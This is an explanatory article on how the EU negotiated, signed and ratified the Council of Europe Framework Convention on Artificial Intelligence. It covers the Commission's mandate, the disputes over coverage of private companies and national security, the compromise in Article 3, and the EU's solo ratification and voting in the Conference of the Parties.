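# The EU and the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence

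## The treaty and the Commission's mandate to negotiate it

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention) is the first binding international treaty on AI. Its full title also names human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments negotiated it from 2022 to 2024, and the Council of Europe (2024) opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The European Union took part in the talks through its executive, the European Commission. The EU signed the Convention in September 2024 and ratified it in May 2026.

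The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, founded in 1949, with 46 member states. It is home to the European Convention on Human Rights and the court that oversees it. It is not part of the EU, although all 27 EU states belong to it, according to the Council of Europe's *Member States* page. The other 19 members include Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine. It is also separate from the similarly named Council of the European Union (the EU Council), the EU institution where the governments of the 27 EU states take decisions. The Council of Europe's decision-making body, the Committee of Ministers, adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 17 May 2024.

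States that join must hold AI activities to a set of principles throughout a system's life, from design to decommissioning. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a think-tank study that draws on seven interviews, lists them: human dignity and autonomy, equality, privacy, transparency and oversight, accountability, reliability, and safe innovation. States must also provide remedies. A person whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to get information about the system and challenge its decisions before a competent authority, and people must be told when they are dealing with a machine. States must keep assessing the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and act on what they find. Their authorities should be able to impose bans or moratoria. The treaty applies existing commitments to AI without creating new human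 rights, and it gives each state considerable freedom in how to meet those commitments.

### From feasibility study to zero draft

Work on the treaty began on 11 September 2019, when the Committee of Ministers set up an Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to find out whether a legal framework was feasible and what it might contain. In its feasibility study of December 2020, CAHAI argued for a new binding treaty rather than a voluntary text or changes to older treaties. Hoxtell reports that a public consultation in spring 2021 found broad support for a new binding treaty, but respondents already disagreed about whether to regulate companies directly and how strong the monitoring should be.

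CAHAI delivered its list of possible elements on 3 December 2021. According to the European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), CAHAI wanted a method for sorting AI systems into low, high and unacceptable risk, with a ban on the last group. It also wanted legal guarantees for individuals, including a right to an effective remedy before a national authority and a right to choose a human over a machine.

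A successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), took over in 2022 and held its first meeting in April. On 30 June the Committee of Ministers told it to work quickly on a binding instrument, focused on general common principles and open to states outside the Council of Europe. The CAI's chair then circulated a "zero draft" for delegations to work from. It covered public and private providers and users of AI, and left out national defence. Some principles and procedural rights would apply to every AI system, whatever its risk. The draft added measures for the public sector and for systems that posed "significant" or "unacceptable" risk, and it included a clause that would let the EU join. The CAI planned to discuss the draft at two plenary sessions in Strasbourg, on 21–23 September and 23–25 November 2022.

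### Why the EU needed a seat of its own

By then the Commission had proposed the AI Act, on 21 April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU were still negotiating it. The proposal, like the zero draft, applied to public and private actors and graded its obligations by risk. If the 27 member states had each agreed to treaty rules that conflicted with the Act, the EU would have had to change its law or leave them in breach of either the treaty or the Act.

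Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) gives the EU exclusive competence (the sole power to act) to conclude an international agreement where doing so "may affect common rules or alter their scope". The European Commission relied on the EU Court of Justice's test, under which an agreement may affect common rules where its subject overlaps with EU law or where EU law already covers that subject to a large extent.

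Because the AI Act was not yet law, the Commission relied on a second line of cases, under which the assessment must also consider the foreseeable development of EU law. On that view, a pending proposal is enough. The Commission also cited rules already in force on product safety, medical devices, machinery, online services, data protection and equal treatment, all of which bear on AI systems. These rules strengthened its claim, because much of the overlap would have remained even if the legislators had rewritten the Act. The claim is weakest on national security, which Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves to each member state alone, and that exception caused problems for the EU Council within weeks.

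### Writing the mandate, August to November 2022

Under Article 218 TFEU, the Commission needs authorisation from the EU Council to open treaty talks. The Commission makes a recommendation to the Council, which then authorises the talks, names the negotiator and may issue negotiating directives. The Commission sent its recommendation on 18 August 2022. Its one-sentence operative article would have authorised the Commission to negotiate the convention with no limit on subject matter.

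With it came 24 draft directives, in the European Commission's *Annex to the Recommendation for a Council Decision* (2022). The most important concern the fit with EU law. The EU was to seek a treaty compatible with single market law, with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and with the proposed AI Act, "taking into account future developments in the legislative process". In other words, the negotiator had to protect a law whose final wording nobody yet knew. Other directives called for:

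- a risk-based approach, with proportionate rules for public and private entities
- no lowering of the protection that EU law already gives to fundamental rights
- room for regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test AI under official supervision
- a disconnection clause, which lets EU states go on applying EU law among themselves in matters the treaty covers
- a provision allowing the EU itself to become a party.

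The Commission also had to consult the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the independent authority that advises EU institutions on privacy. Its *Opinion 20/2022 on the Recommendation for a Council Decision* (13 October 2022) supported opening the talks but objected to the order of priorities. The first directive on general objectives and the first on substance both began with the single market. The EDPS called this market-centric and thought it out of place in a treaty from a human rights organisation.

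This reflected a disagreement about the treaty's purpose. The Commission wanted it to fit the AI Act, while the EDPS wanted it to fill gaps in the Act. The proposed Act did not mention the people affected by AI systems, an omission the EDPS had earlier called a blind spot, whereas the treaty's zero draft defined an "AI subject" and gave that person procedural rights. The EDPS therefore asked for a directive on minimum safeguards for such people, and for high-risk systems to be assessed independently rather than by their makers. It also strongly recommended that the EU seek bans on uses including social scoring by public authorities or companies, automated recognition of people in public spaces, biometric sorting by ethnicity or sexual orientation, and police use of profiling to predict crimes. The list also included emotion recognition, with exceptions for health and research.

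The EDPS finished its opinion on 13 October, too late for the first rounds of revision in the EU Council. National officials had discussed the Commission's text on 8 September in the EU Council's working party on telecommunications, and had sent in written comments. By 7 October the Czech government, which held the EU Council's rotating presidency, had turned these comments into two compromise versions. Both versions rewrote one directive to open with respect for human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They still put the single market first in the two directives that the EDPS criticised, and neither named any use of AI that the treaty should forbid.

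The two versions, Options A and B in the EU Council's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), both narrowed the authorisation to matters of exclusive competence and added a substantive legal basis, Article 114 TFEU, the EU's general power to harmonise single market rules. They differed on national security, which the zero draft covered but the AI Act, according to the presidency, did not.

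Option A allowed for the possibility that the treaty might deal with national security. A recital reserved that subject to the member states, and an article provided for close cooperation wherever the talks fell partly within EU competence and partly within national competence. Under Option B, the Commission would have had to make the treaty's scope match that of the AI Act, which would have excluded national security. That left less reason to mention shared competence, and Option B did not mention it. The choice also determined how much of the treaty the governments could regard as their own responsibility.

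The working party agreed a final text on 27 October, and the EU Council adopted it on 21 November. *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022) follows Option A on both points. It authorises the Commission to open negotiations for the EU "as regards matters falling within the exclusive competence of the Union", on the basis of directives in an addendum. The Commission must consult the telecommunications working party regularly and report to the EU Council, in writing if asked. Member states keep their right to take part in the talks, and the Decision leaves open whether they may later sign or ratify the treaty themselves.

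### The Commission's objections

The Commission accepted the mandate but disputed its terms. In a written statement of 16 November 2022, it called two of the additions "legally incorrect". The EU Council circulated the statement with its *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022).

One issue was the legal basis. The Commission argued that an authorisation to negotiate presupposes only that the EU has some power in the field, without settling which one. The other side in a negotiation can raise any subject, so the right legal basis for an agreement becomes clear only once its content is known. This is a fair point about sequence, because in November 2022 the delegations had barely begun work on the text, and single market law was a slightly odd basis for a draft about human rights and democracy.

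The Commission also objected to the limit to exclusive competence. It wanted authority to negotiate on every matter where the EU has powers, including those it shares with the member states, because otherwise it might be unable to speak when a shared matter came up in the talks. It added that the limit might make no difference, since, judging by the zero draft, the entire convention might fall within exclusive competence because of its overlap with the AI Act and other EU legislation.

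The text of the EU Council's Decision partly supports this last argument. In Recital 6, the EU Council accepts that concluding the convention may affect common EU rules, and makes no exception for any part of it. Yet Article 2 provides for talks that fall partly within national competence, and the recital on national security also implies that some competence is national. The EU Council thus accepted the Commission's premise but not its conclusion. The two sides did not have to settle this disagreement in 2022, because the Commission could negotiate on all the main chapters under either reading. The Commission reserved its rights and started work. The disagreement over competence returned when the EU had to sign, and MLex's *EU’s signature of world’s first AI treaty faces delay amid deadlock* describes a clash over who had the competence to do so.

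### The delay in Strasbourg

The CAI had to wait while the EU Council was drafting. At the CAI's September plenary, the Commission unexpectedly issued a statement asking for more time to align the zero draft with the AI Act. Global Partners Digital, which attended the CAI as an observer, reports in *Why the EU should reconsider its stance* (2022) that EU states could not negotiate individually until the Commission had its mandate. The CAI postponed its November plenary to 2023.

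Hoxtell concludes that Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until they had a mandate and guidelines from the member states, and negotiations did not begin in earnest until spring 2023. The study cites interviews with a civil society representative and a Commission representative. The Commission interview makes the finding hard to dismiss, since the Commission had little to gain from admitting to the delay. Hoxtell also reports friction with other delegations and with the CAI, and the Commission representative is again among the sources.

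Civil society observers protested at the time. In AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society responds to the Council of Europe Treaty on AI*, eight organisations jointly wrote that the EU's statement "essentially suspends" its members' participation. Almost half of the Council of Europe's members are outside the EU and would get no protection from the AI Act, so the organisations objected to delaying the treaty for the EU's convenience. They also objected to aligning the treaty with the Act at all, because the treaty was a fundamental rights instrument and the Act regulated a market. They opposed the EU's call for a substantial revision of how the CAI communicated and consulted, and defended the existing rules that let observers take part in the drafting. The EU had suggested that the CAI work on less contentious provisions in the meantime, such as the preamble, but the organisations feared that this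 would only delay the hard questions further.

The Commission spoke for the EU at the CAI's plenary of 1–3 February 2023, where delegations concentrated on the preamble, the final clauses and the follow-up mechanism, according to the European Commission's *Negotiations for an international convention on AI proceed*. The timetable kept slipping after the Commission received its mandate. By June the CAI had cancelled a September plenary that was meant to endorse the final text, and Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (2023) described the treaty's schedule as fully aligned with that of the AI Act. This suited the Commission, which could now expect to know what the AI Act would say before it agreed to the treaty. But this does not show that the Commission caused the later delays, because by then the delegations were also fighting over whether the treaty should bind private companies.

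The Commission's mandate was not enough to hold 27 governments to one position, because the votes in the CAI belonged to the Council of Europe's 46 member states. The Commission therefore depended on national delegations, which sometimes had views of their own. To keep them together, it relied on the duty of sincere cooperation in Article 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union, which obliges the EU and its members to help each other carry out their tasks under the EU treaties. Recital 11 of the Decision applies this duty to the negotiations. Because all EU states also belong to the Council of Europe, those present at the talks should support the EU's negotiator. The presidency's October draft also provided for a meeting of national officials before each negotiating session and a written report from the Commission afterwards.

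Hoxtell found that the Commission managed this coordination tightly and invoked the duty to keep the member states united. Member states also influenced the Commission. Its draft directives had called for meaningful participation by civil society, and it at first favoured an open drafting process. It gave in when some EU governments sided with the United States and the United Kingdom, which wanted the drafting done behind closed doors.

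## The disputes over private companies and national security

Once the Commission had its mandate, the hardest argument in the CAI was about private companies. Delegations proposed two models. Under opt-in, the treaty would cover public bodies and the companies working for them, and each state could add the rest of its private sector. Under opt-out, the treaty would cover all companies unless a state exempted them. A state could keep its companies out under either model, but under opt-out it would have to announce that it was exempting them from a human rights treaty.

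The United States, backed by the UK, Canada, Japan and Israel, wanted the treaty to cover companies only if a party opted in, while the Commission wanted it to cover them by default. The UK had a vote as a member of the Council of Europe, while the other four countries took part as observers. The CAI kept negotiating positions confidential (Stoyanova, 2025, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*), so accounts of who wanted what rest largely on leaks to journalists and on Hoxtell's interviews.

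### The reasons on each side

The US position followed from the limits of presidential power. Congress had not passed a general AI law, so the Biden administration could act only within existing statutes, mainly through executive orders. Its order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. Hoxtell reports that US negotiators could accept rules for government contractors because Congress had already let the executive set the terms on which contractors develop and use AI. The executive had no comparable authority over other companies, and the negotiators did not want a treaty to set rules before Congress had done so.

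This explains why the US could not accept the obligations for its own companies, but not why the default had to change for every other country. In a letter to Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, civil society groups argued that if US law was the obstacle, the US should take an exception for itself and let the others keep their safeguards. The letter appears in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024), a report by an Icelandic member of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, a body of national parliamentarians. Euractiv suggested in June 2023 that Washington preferred opt-in because using the opt-out that treaties normally allow would have been embarrassing.

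The Commission argued that AI can harm people's rights no matter who operates it, so a treaty limited to the public sector would miss much of the problem. Commission officials told Hoxtell that the treaty should make clear that companies have responsibilities, even if states had some freedom in how to enforce them. Covering companies by default was also the option closest to the AI Act.

However, the Commission also wanted the treaty to have international reach, which a document from the Council of the EU lists among the EU's objectives in the talks. The AI Act would bind companies in the EU whatever the treaty said, so strict treaty terms would add little protection there, while a US signature would give the treaty more influence abroad. Germany, France, Spain, Czechia, Estonia, Ireland, Hungary and Romania all put wide membership ahead of an ambitious text. According to Hoxtell, the Commission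 broadly shared that preference, which made it hard to keep insisting that the treaty cover private companies.

### From the zero draft to the March 2024 text

At a plenary around the start of June 2023, the US proposed replacing the zero draft's coverage of both public and private actors with an opt-in clause. The convention would cover AI used by the state or on its behalf, and beyond that each party could "declare the extent to which this Convention shall apply within its jurisdiction". Euractiv reported that the CAI's secretariat tolerated the idea because it wanted many countries to join. One anonymous source also said the Council of Europe hoped the US would fund promotion of the treaty, as it already did for the Council's cybercrime convention.

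The CAI published a new working draft in July. Stoyanova found that it no longer contained the terms "AI provider" and "AI user", through which the zero draft had regulated companies directly. It also omitted the term "AI subject" and the specific rights attached to it, such as human review of decisions, which the EDPS had welcomed in 2022.

The delegations had still not agreed on scope when the Council of Europe published the next draft on 18 December 2023. It set out three options:

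- Option A applied the treaty to all AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, with no distinction between public and private actors.
- Option B applied it to public authorities and those acting for them, and required each party to take "appropriate steps" on other private entities.
- Option C covered everyone in principle, but for private entities each party would only undertake to address risks "progressively".

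The talks deadlocked in January 2024. *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump, reports that the US and its allies threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. The Commission offered an opt-out as a concession. According to National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?* (2024), the opt-out would have let states release private entities from certain obligations, subject to time limits.

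The draft that delegations received before the final plenary contained opt-out clauses. One version set strict conditions for opting out and still required states that did so to take steps to address private-sector risks. Ævarsdóttir preferred Option A but would have accepted this version, because the treaty would have covered companies by default and she expected only a minority of states to exempt them. The US did not accept it. CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe’s AI treaty* reported that month that several EU governments were by then openly supporting a limited scope. The Commission had no vote of its own and could not easily refuse a compromise that EU governments wanted.

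The last plenary opened in Strasbourg on 11 March 2024. The official report, the Council of Europe's *10th Plenary Meeting* (2024), records that its chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, asked everyone to show flexibility. CADE's *Landmark agreement reached on Council of Europe’s AI treaty* describes a late-evening plenary session and bargaining mainly between the Commission and the US. A drafting group open only to potential parties wrote the compromise, and the plenary approved it by 14 March. Ævarsdóttir, who could attend the plenary but not the drafting group, complained that this left no time for meaningful analysis or debate.

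### What Article 3(1) requires

The final text divides AI activities into two groups. Article 3(1)(a) covers the first, requiring each party to apply the Convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) is an aid to understanding the text, not an authoritative interpretation. It defines a public authority as any public-law body at any level, or a private person exercising official powers. It also extends the first group to companies that work under government contracts or provide public services. Stoyanova notes that this broadly follows general international law on when a state must answer for private conduct, though she sees room for dispute over what counts as acting on a state's behalf.

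Article 3(1)(b) deals with all other private actors. Each party "shall address risks and impacts" from their AI activities in a manner that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose. Article 1 defines that purpose as making AI activities fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In a declaration to the Council of Europe's Secretary General, on signing or ratifying, each party must state how it will do this. It has two choices:

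- apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, which contain the treaty's principles and its duties on remedies and risk management
- take "other appropriate measures".

A party can amend its declaration at any time. The Council of Europe text does not limit the direction of the change, so a government could add companies to the full regime or later remove them. Either way, it may not reduce its existing international human rights obligations. Article 24 requires each party to report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done under both (a) and (b).

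According to the explanatory report, a state that chooses "other appropriate measures" must do more than acknowledge a risk. It must adopt or maintain measures that give effect to its duty to address the risk. Those measures need not include new legislation, and the Council of Europe accepts that they may be voluntary. A government could plausibly rely on existing consumer law and an industry code.

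If a welfare agency uses software to score benefit claims for the risk of fraud, Article 3(1)(a) applies. The state must have measures to prevent discrimination and to assess and document the risks. If the tool could significantly affect human rights, the state must also give claimants a way to complain and provide for them to receive, where appropriate, enough information to contest a decision. The state has the same duties if the agency hires a company to run the tool, because the company is acting for the agency.

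Suppose the company also sells the tool to a private insurer, which uses it to flag suspicious claims. A customer faces much the same risk of a false accusation, but the insurer is acting on its own behalf, so Article 3(1)(b) applies. If the state has chosen to apply Chapters II to VI to companies, it must provide the same kinds of protection for the insurer's customers. If it has chosen other measures, it must still address the risk of wrongful or discriminatory scores, but it could do so through ordinary insurance supervision or a voluntary code. In that case, the treaty would not require it to secure Article 14's rights to information and complaint against the insurer. If the insurer were running a public benefit scheme for the government, that work would fall under Article 3(1)(a).

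When Norway signed the Council of Europe treaty in September 2024, it declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. Ukraine, which signed in May 2025, chose to take other appropriate measures but did not name any. Once both countries ratify, an insurer's customers in Norway could expect the treaty's specific safeguards, while those in Ukraine would depend on whatever measures their government selects. The EU made its declaration when it ratified in May 2026. The other 18 signatories have no declaration on record, which Article 3 allows until they ratify.

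### Did the opt-in model win?

Commentators often say that the US opt-in option prevailed. National Law Review called it victorious, and Hoxtell reaches the same conclusion, although the Commission won the requirement for states to declare their approach. In GZERO Media's *Europe adopts first “binding” treaty on AI*, the Eurasia Group analyst Nick Reiners argued that the treaty was not especially binding because parties had to opt in.

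The US got what it said it needed, since no party has to apply the treaty's detailed obligations to private companies. But the final text requires more than the US proposal of June 2023, under which a government that made no declaration would have had no obligations concerning private companies. Under Article 3(1)(b), every party must address the risks these companies create, declare how it will do so and report on the results. The wording is also firmer than Option C in the December draft, because the drafters removed "progressively" and replaced an undertaking to take steps with a direct duty to address the risks.

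Article 3(1)(b) of the treaty makes each party choose between two approaches to private companies and imposes a minimum duty under either, so neither side got the default it wanted. Stoyanova reads this duty as a positive obligation, meaning that a state must protect people from harm by others as well as refrain from harming them itself. The European Convention on Human Rights imposes similar duties. She finds it hard to draw a clear line between the two choices.

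Her reading fits the text, but it may make the second choice look stronger than it will be in practice. If voluntary measures can satisfy the duty, other parties will struggle to show that a government has breached it unless that government has done almost nothing. The Conference of the Parties, which will oversee the treaty, can make only non-binding recommendations on this point. The US therefore won most of the argument over what states must require of companies, but the Commission prevented the treaty from leaving companies out altogether, which is more than an opt-in would have achieved.

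### Reversed positions on national security

The US argued that the treaty should cover national security, while the Commission argued for a narrower scope. US officials reasoned that any government might one day apply to join. If the treaty covered national security, Hoxtell reports, countries such as China could not join without accepting limits on the uses of AI most open to abuse. The officials also thought that states that respected human rights should not exempt themselves on security grounds if they wanted the treaty to set a global standard.

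The Commission could not agree to this. Its 2021 proposal for the AI Act excluded military uses but did not expressly exclude national security, and for a time it was unclear what position the Commission could take in Strasbourg. Member states insisted that security, intelligence and defence remain outside the Act, and the final Act excluded them. The EU Council gave the Commission no mandate to include national security in the treaty, and the US eventually accepted that the EU and other states would not change their position. The Commission also sought to exclude law enforcement, according to National Law Review, but did not succeed.

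Article 3 contains three limits on scope:

- Under Article 3(2), a party need not apply the Convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests".
- Under Article 3(3), the Convention does not apply to research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- Under Article 3(4), national defence is outside the treaty entirely.

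The national security exception applies whether a public body or a company carries out the activity. According to the explanatory report, the treaty still covers the civilian uses of a system that also has security uses, and it covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. The welfare agency in the earlier example could not avoid the treaty merely because its tool helped to detect crime.

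Article 3(2) adds an "understanding" that security activities will comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. Hoxtell counts this as a victory for civil society. The victory was limited, because the Council of Europe draft of December 2023 had stronger wording. Two of its options exempted activities only if they protected "essential" national security interests and complied with international law. The final text drops "essential" and makes compliance with international law an understanding rather than a condition.

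### Criticisms of the scope and the replies

As the talks ended in March 2024, civil society groups, academics and others published an open letter asking negotiators to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject blanket exemptions for security and defence. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch had already warned of "a blank check for Big Tech". The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, an observer at the talks, told the final plenary that treating companies separately left an important gap in protection. The CAI took note of the statement and approved the text.

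Schneider, quoted by Hoxtell, answered that AI governance had to be "binding yet flexible" so that countries could fit the obligations into their own legal systems. According to the explanatory report, the drafters expect states that do not apply the full obligations to companies to develop their approach over time. This is a reasonable defence of a treaty meant for countries with different laws, but it depends on states tightening their rules later, which Article 3 does not require.

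The drafters responded to criticism of the national security exemption by saying that human rights law still applies. The Council of Europe states that security measures that interfere with rights must have a legal basis and, where existing treaties require it, be necessary and proportionate. The Conference of INGOs, which represents non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, argued that security agencies need no exemption if the treaty only adapts existing rights to AI. In practice, the exemption lets agencies avoid the treaty's specific duties to assess and document AI risks.

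In its April 2024 opinion, the Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) welcomed the treaty but unanimously called the separate rules for companies "a significant loophole", according to PACE's announcement. It objected partly on legal grounds, because the case law of the European Court of Human Rights already requires states to protect people from abuses by private actors. Article 3(1)(b) answers part of this objection by forbidding any reduction of existing obligations, so Council of Europe members remain bound by that case law even if they choose "other measures". It does less to answer the objection for the US, Canada and Japan, which are outside the court's jurisdiction.

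Ævarsdóttir thought it unrealistic to reopen the compromise on companies. The Assembly instead urged all member states to apply the full obligations to companies, and hoped that reporting and peer pressure would gradually influence the rest. It did propose amendments on security, which would have let states restrict the treaty only where "necessary" for national security or defence and removed the separate exclusion of defence.

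The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty in May without either change. The explanatory report attributes the exclusion of national defence to the Council of Europe's statute, which puts defence outside the organisation's remit. The statute does not exclude national security, as Ævarsdóttir pointed out, so the treaty's exclusion of it was a political choice.

The EDPS, which was a member of the EU's delegation, called the draft a potential "missed opportunity" in its statement of 11 March (EDPS, 2024). It warned that the draft's general provisions would lead countries to apply the treaty differently. It also said that limiting the treaty to public bodies would contradict the Committee of Ministers' instruction to write one of a "transversal character", which would apply across sectors. The drafters said the general wording was deliberate, because they wanted principles that states could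 apply as circumstances changed. Article 3(1)(b), which negotiators settled the same week as the statement, partly addressed the complaint about public bodies.

The EDPS also renewed its 2022 call for bans, or "red lines". It cited as a precedent the Council of Europe's biomedicine convention, which has a protocol prohibiting human cloning. The negotiators responded with Article 16(4), which requires each party to assess whether it needs a ban or moratorium on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This leaves the EDPS's call largely unmet, because the treaty names no prohibited use and a government can decide after its assessment that it needs no bans.

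## Signature, EU ratification and the wait for entry into force

The Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention on 17 May 2024, which fixed its wording but did not bind anyone to it. The EU and each government still had to sign the treaty to signal that they intended to join, and then ratify it to commit themselves. The EU took two years to complete these steps, and by October 2026 no other signatory had completed them.

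### The EU's steps from signature to ratification

The EU Council must adopt one decision to let the Commission sign a treaty and another to commit the EU to it. It took the first decision on 28 August 2024. *Council Decision on the signing, on behalf of the European Union* (2024), which became Decision 2024/2218, authorised the signature subject to later conclusion, so the EU remained free not to ratify. Under general treaty law, a signatory must only avoid defeating a treaty's purpose in the meantime.

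The Decision also ended the dispute over competence that had threatened to delay the signature. The EU Council now accepted the Commission's 2022 suggestion that the whole treaty fell within the EU's exclusive competence.

The EU signed the convention in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* lists the other signatories that day as the US, the UK, Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway and San Marino.

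Nine months later, on 3 June 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reached the EU Council and opened the procedure for conclusion, the EU's internal decision to be bound. The EU Council then needed the European Parliament's consent, because the treaty falls in a field where Parliament makes law jointly with the member states' governments. Parliament could accept or refuse the treaty but not amend it.

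Parliament's committees for the internal market and for civil liberties jointly recommended acceptance, and Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. According to HowTheyVote.eu, which publishes Parliament's recorded votes, no members of the European People's Party, the Socialists and Democrats, Renew Europe or the Greens voted against or abstained, and one member of the Left abstained. Most of the opposition came from two groups on the right, Patriots for Europe with 56 votes against and Europe of Sovereign Nations with 25. The European Conservatives and Reformists mostly abstained.

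The EU Council concluded the treaty on 21 April 2026 in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), which also approved the declarations the EU would submit. This completed the EU's internal approval, but the step that counts towards other countries is ratification. According to the Council of Europe (2026), the EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 at a session of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, Moldova. The Council of Europe calls the EU the Convention's first party, but the treaty's obligations do not apply to anyone until it enters into force.

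### Why the 27 member states are not joining

In recital 5 of the 2026 Decision, the EU Council finds that the Convention and the AI Act coincide "to a large extent" in whom and what they cover and in what they require. The recital lists other EU laws that also overlap with the Convention, namely those on discrimination, data protection, online platforms, political advertising, product safety and liability for defective products. Under the Article 3(2) TFEU test, this overlap gives the EU exclusive competence to conclude the Convention, so the EU Council decides that "only the Union should become a party".

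The argument is stronger than it was in 2022, because the EU adopted the AI Act on 13 June 2024, before the EU Council authorised the signature. Recital 4 states that both the Convention and the Act exclude national security, the subject most clearly reserved to the member states. This reading of the Convention is slightly loose, since Article 3(2) allows a party to exclude national security but does not require it. The EU has excluded it, however, so no national competence is involved there.

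The last step in recital 5 is weaker than the others, because the law permitted sole EU membership but did not require it. Where the EU has exclusive competence, member states cannot join on their own authority, but Article 2(1) TFEU lets the EU empower them to act. The EU could therefore have authorised its member states to ratify alongside it. The EU Council knew this, because recital 6 keeps that option open.

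Under Article 216(2) TFEU, an agreement that the EU concludes binds the member states as well as the EU's institutions. Once the Convention is in force, a German ministry will therefore have to respect it as a matter of EU law, although Germany itself is not a party.

### One party or 27 votes

Joining alone creates a problem for the EU in the Conference of the Parties, which will issue recommendations on interpreting and applying the treaty. The Convention does not set the number of votes each party has, so the parties must settle that in rules of procedure, which they are to adopt by consensus within twelve months of entry into force.

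If every party had one vote, the EU would have the same voting power as San Marino. Treaties that admit the EU, such as the UN climate convention, often avoid this by giving it as many votes as it has member states among the parties. That formula would not help here, because no EU member state will be a party. The EU Council therefore aims, in recital 6, to obtain 27 votes for the EU, one for each member state.

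Other parties have good reason to resist giving the EU 27 votes. If the treaty entered into force with the minimum of five parties and each of the others had one vote, the EU would hold 27 of the 31 votes. If all 21 current signatories ratified, it would still hold 27 of 47, or 57%, enough to win any decision taken by simple majority. The EU responds that its member states make up a similar share of the Council of Europe, 27 of 46 members. Because the rules need consensus, any party, including the EU, can block a proposal to give the EU either one vote or 27.

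If the EU fails to get its 27 votes "despite its best efforts", the Commission should propose that the member states be empowered to join alongside the EU. They would be exercising a power delegated by the EU, so the EU would keep its exclusive competence. This fallback appears in a recital, which explains a decision but creates no duties of its own, and the EU's legislators would have to accept the Commission's proposal. Each state would then have to ratify, and the recital does not oblige all 27 to do so.

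The EU's votes matter more for interpreting the treaty than for amending it. Under Article 28, the Committee of Ministers must approve an amendment and every party must then accept it, so the EU could veto one regardless of its voting weight. A larger vote would mainly help the EU with recommendations and practical matters, such as the form of the reports that parties must submit.

The governments also secured a good deal of control over what the Commission does in the Conference:

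- The EU Council adopts the EU's position, on a proposal from the Commission, whenever the Conference is to take a decision with legal effects, including the vote on its rules of procedure.
- The EU Council must have a part in forming every other position too, "whatever its nature".
- The Commission will invite each member state to send one representative with the EU delegation.
- The Commission should not discuss national security in the Conference or take any position on it.

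If the EU gets its 27 votes, the Commission will cast them after "enhanced coordination" with the member states. In recital 8, the EU Council adds that it will reassess the division of powers for any future treaty, on AI or any other subject, and for any amendment to this one. These terms were already in the 2024 signing decision, and they look like a compromise over competence. The Commission gained recognition that the EU had competence over the whole treaty, while the governments kept some influence over how the Commission votes and avoided setting a precedent.

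### Five ratifications, at least three from outside the EU

Article 30 requires five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, to ratify the convention before it can enter into force. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member of the Council of Europe. Its 27 states are members but are not joining the convention, so all three must come from the 19 members outside the EU.

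The Dutch government's treaty record, as it stood on 23 October 2026, lists 21 signatories and a single ratification, the EU's.

| Group | Signed | Ratified | Counts towards the five | Counts towards the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Council of Europe members outside the EU (19) | 15 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| States outside the Council of Europe | 5 | 0 | Yes | No |

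The treaty needs four more ratifications. Three must come from countries in the second row, and the fourth could come from that group or from Canada, Israel, Japan, the US or Uruguay. Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye are the only Council of Europe members outside the EU that have not signed.

The fifth ratification starts a three-month waiting period, and the treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after that period ends. A fifth ratification in mid-December 2026, for example, would bring it into force on 1 April 2027.

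The EU's decision to join alone has made this threshold harder to reach. If it had authorised its member states to ratify as well, any four of them could have brought the treaty into force together with the EU. The fallback in recital 6 does not solve this, because the parties will settle the voting rules only after entry into force. However, 27 national ratification procedures would also have caused delays, and a Conference made up only of the EU and its members would have been a poor start for a treaty meant to be global.

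The Convention is not yet in force, although some websites report that it is. An August 2025 update to Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, wrongly said that the UK, France, Norway and Moldova had ratified the treaty and that it would take effect on 1 November 2025. The Dutch record lists none of the four as having ratified, and France has not signed.

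### Progress outside the EU

Canada, Japan, Liechtenstein, Switzerland, Ukraine, Uruguay and Bosnia and Herzegovina signed in 2025, and Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania signed in the first half of 2026. Ratification is slower because governments usually check their laws first, and some also have to decide what to do about private companies.

Norway has taken the most direct step towards ratifying. In June 2025 its government opened a consultation on a law to bring the AI Act into Norwegian law, and also asked for views on ratifying the Convention. Norway's national human rights institution supported both the law and ratification in *Ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025). The ministry assumed that the new law would be enough to carry out the Convention. The University of Oslo called the ministry's assessment of the Convention inadequate. The consultation closed on 30 September 2025, and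 more than a year later Norway had not ratified the Convention.

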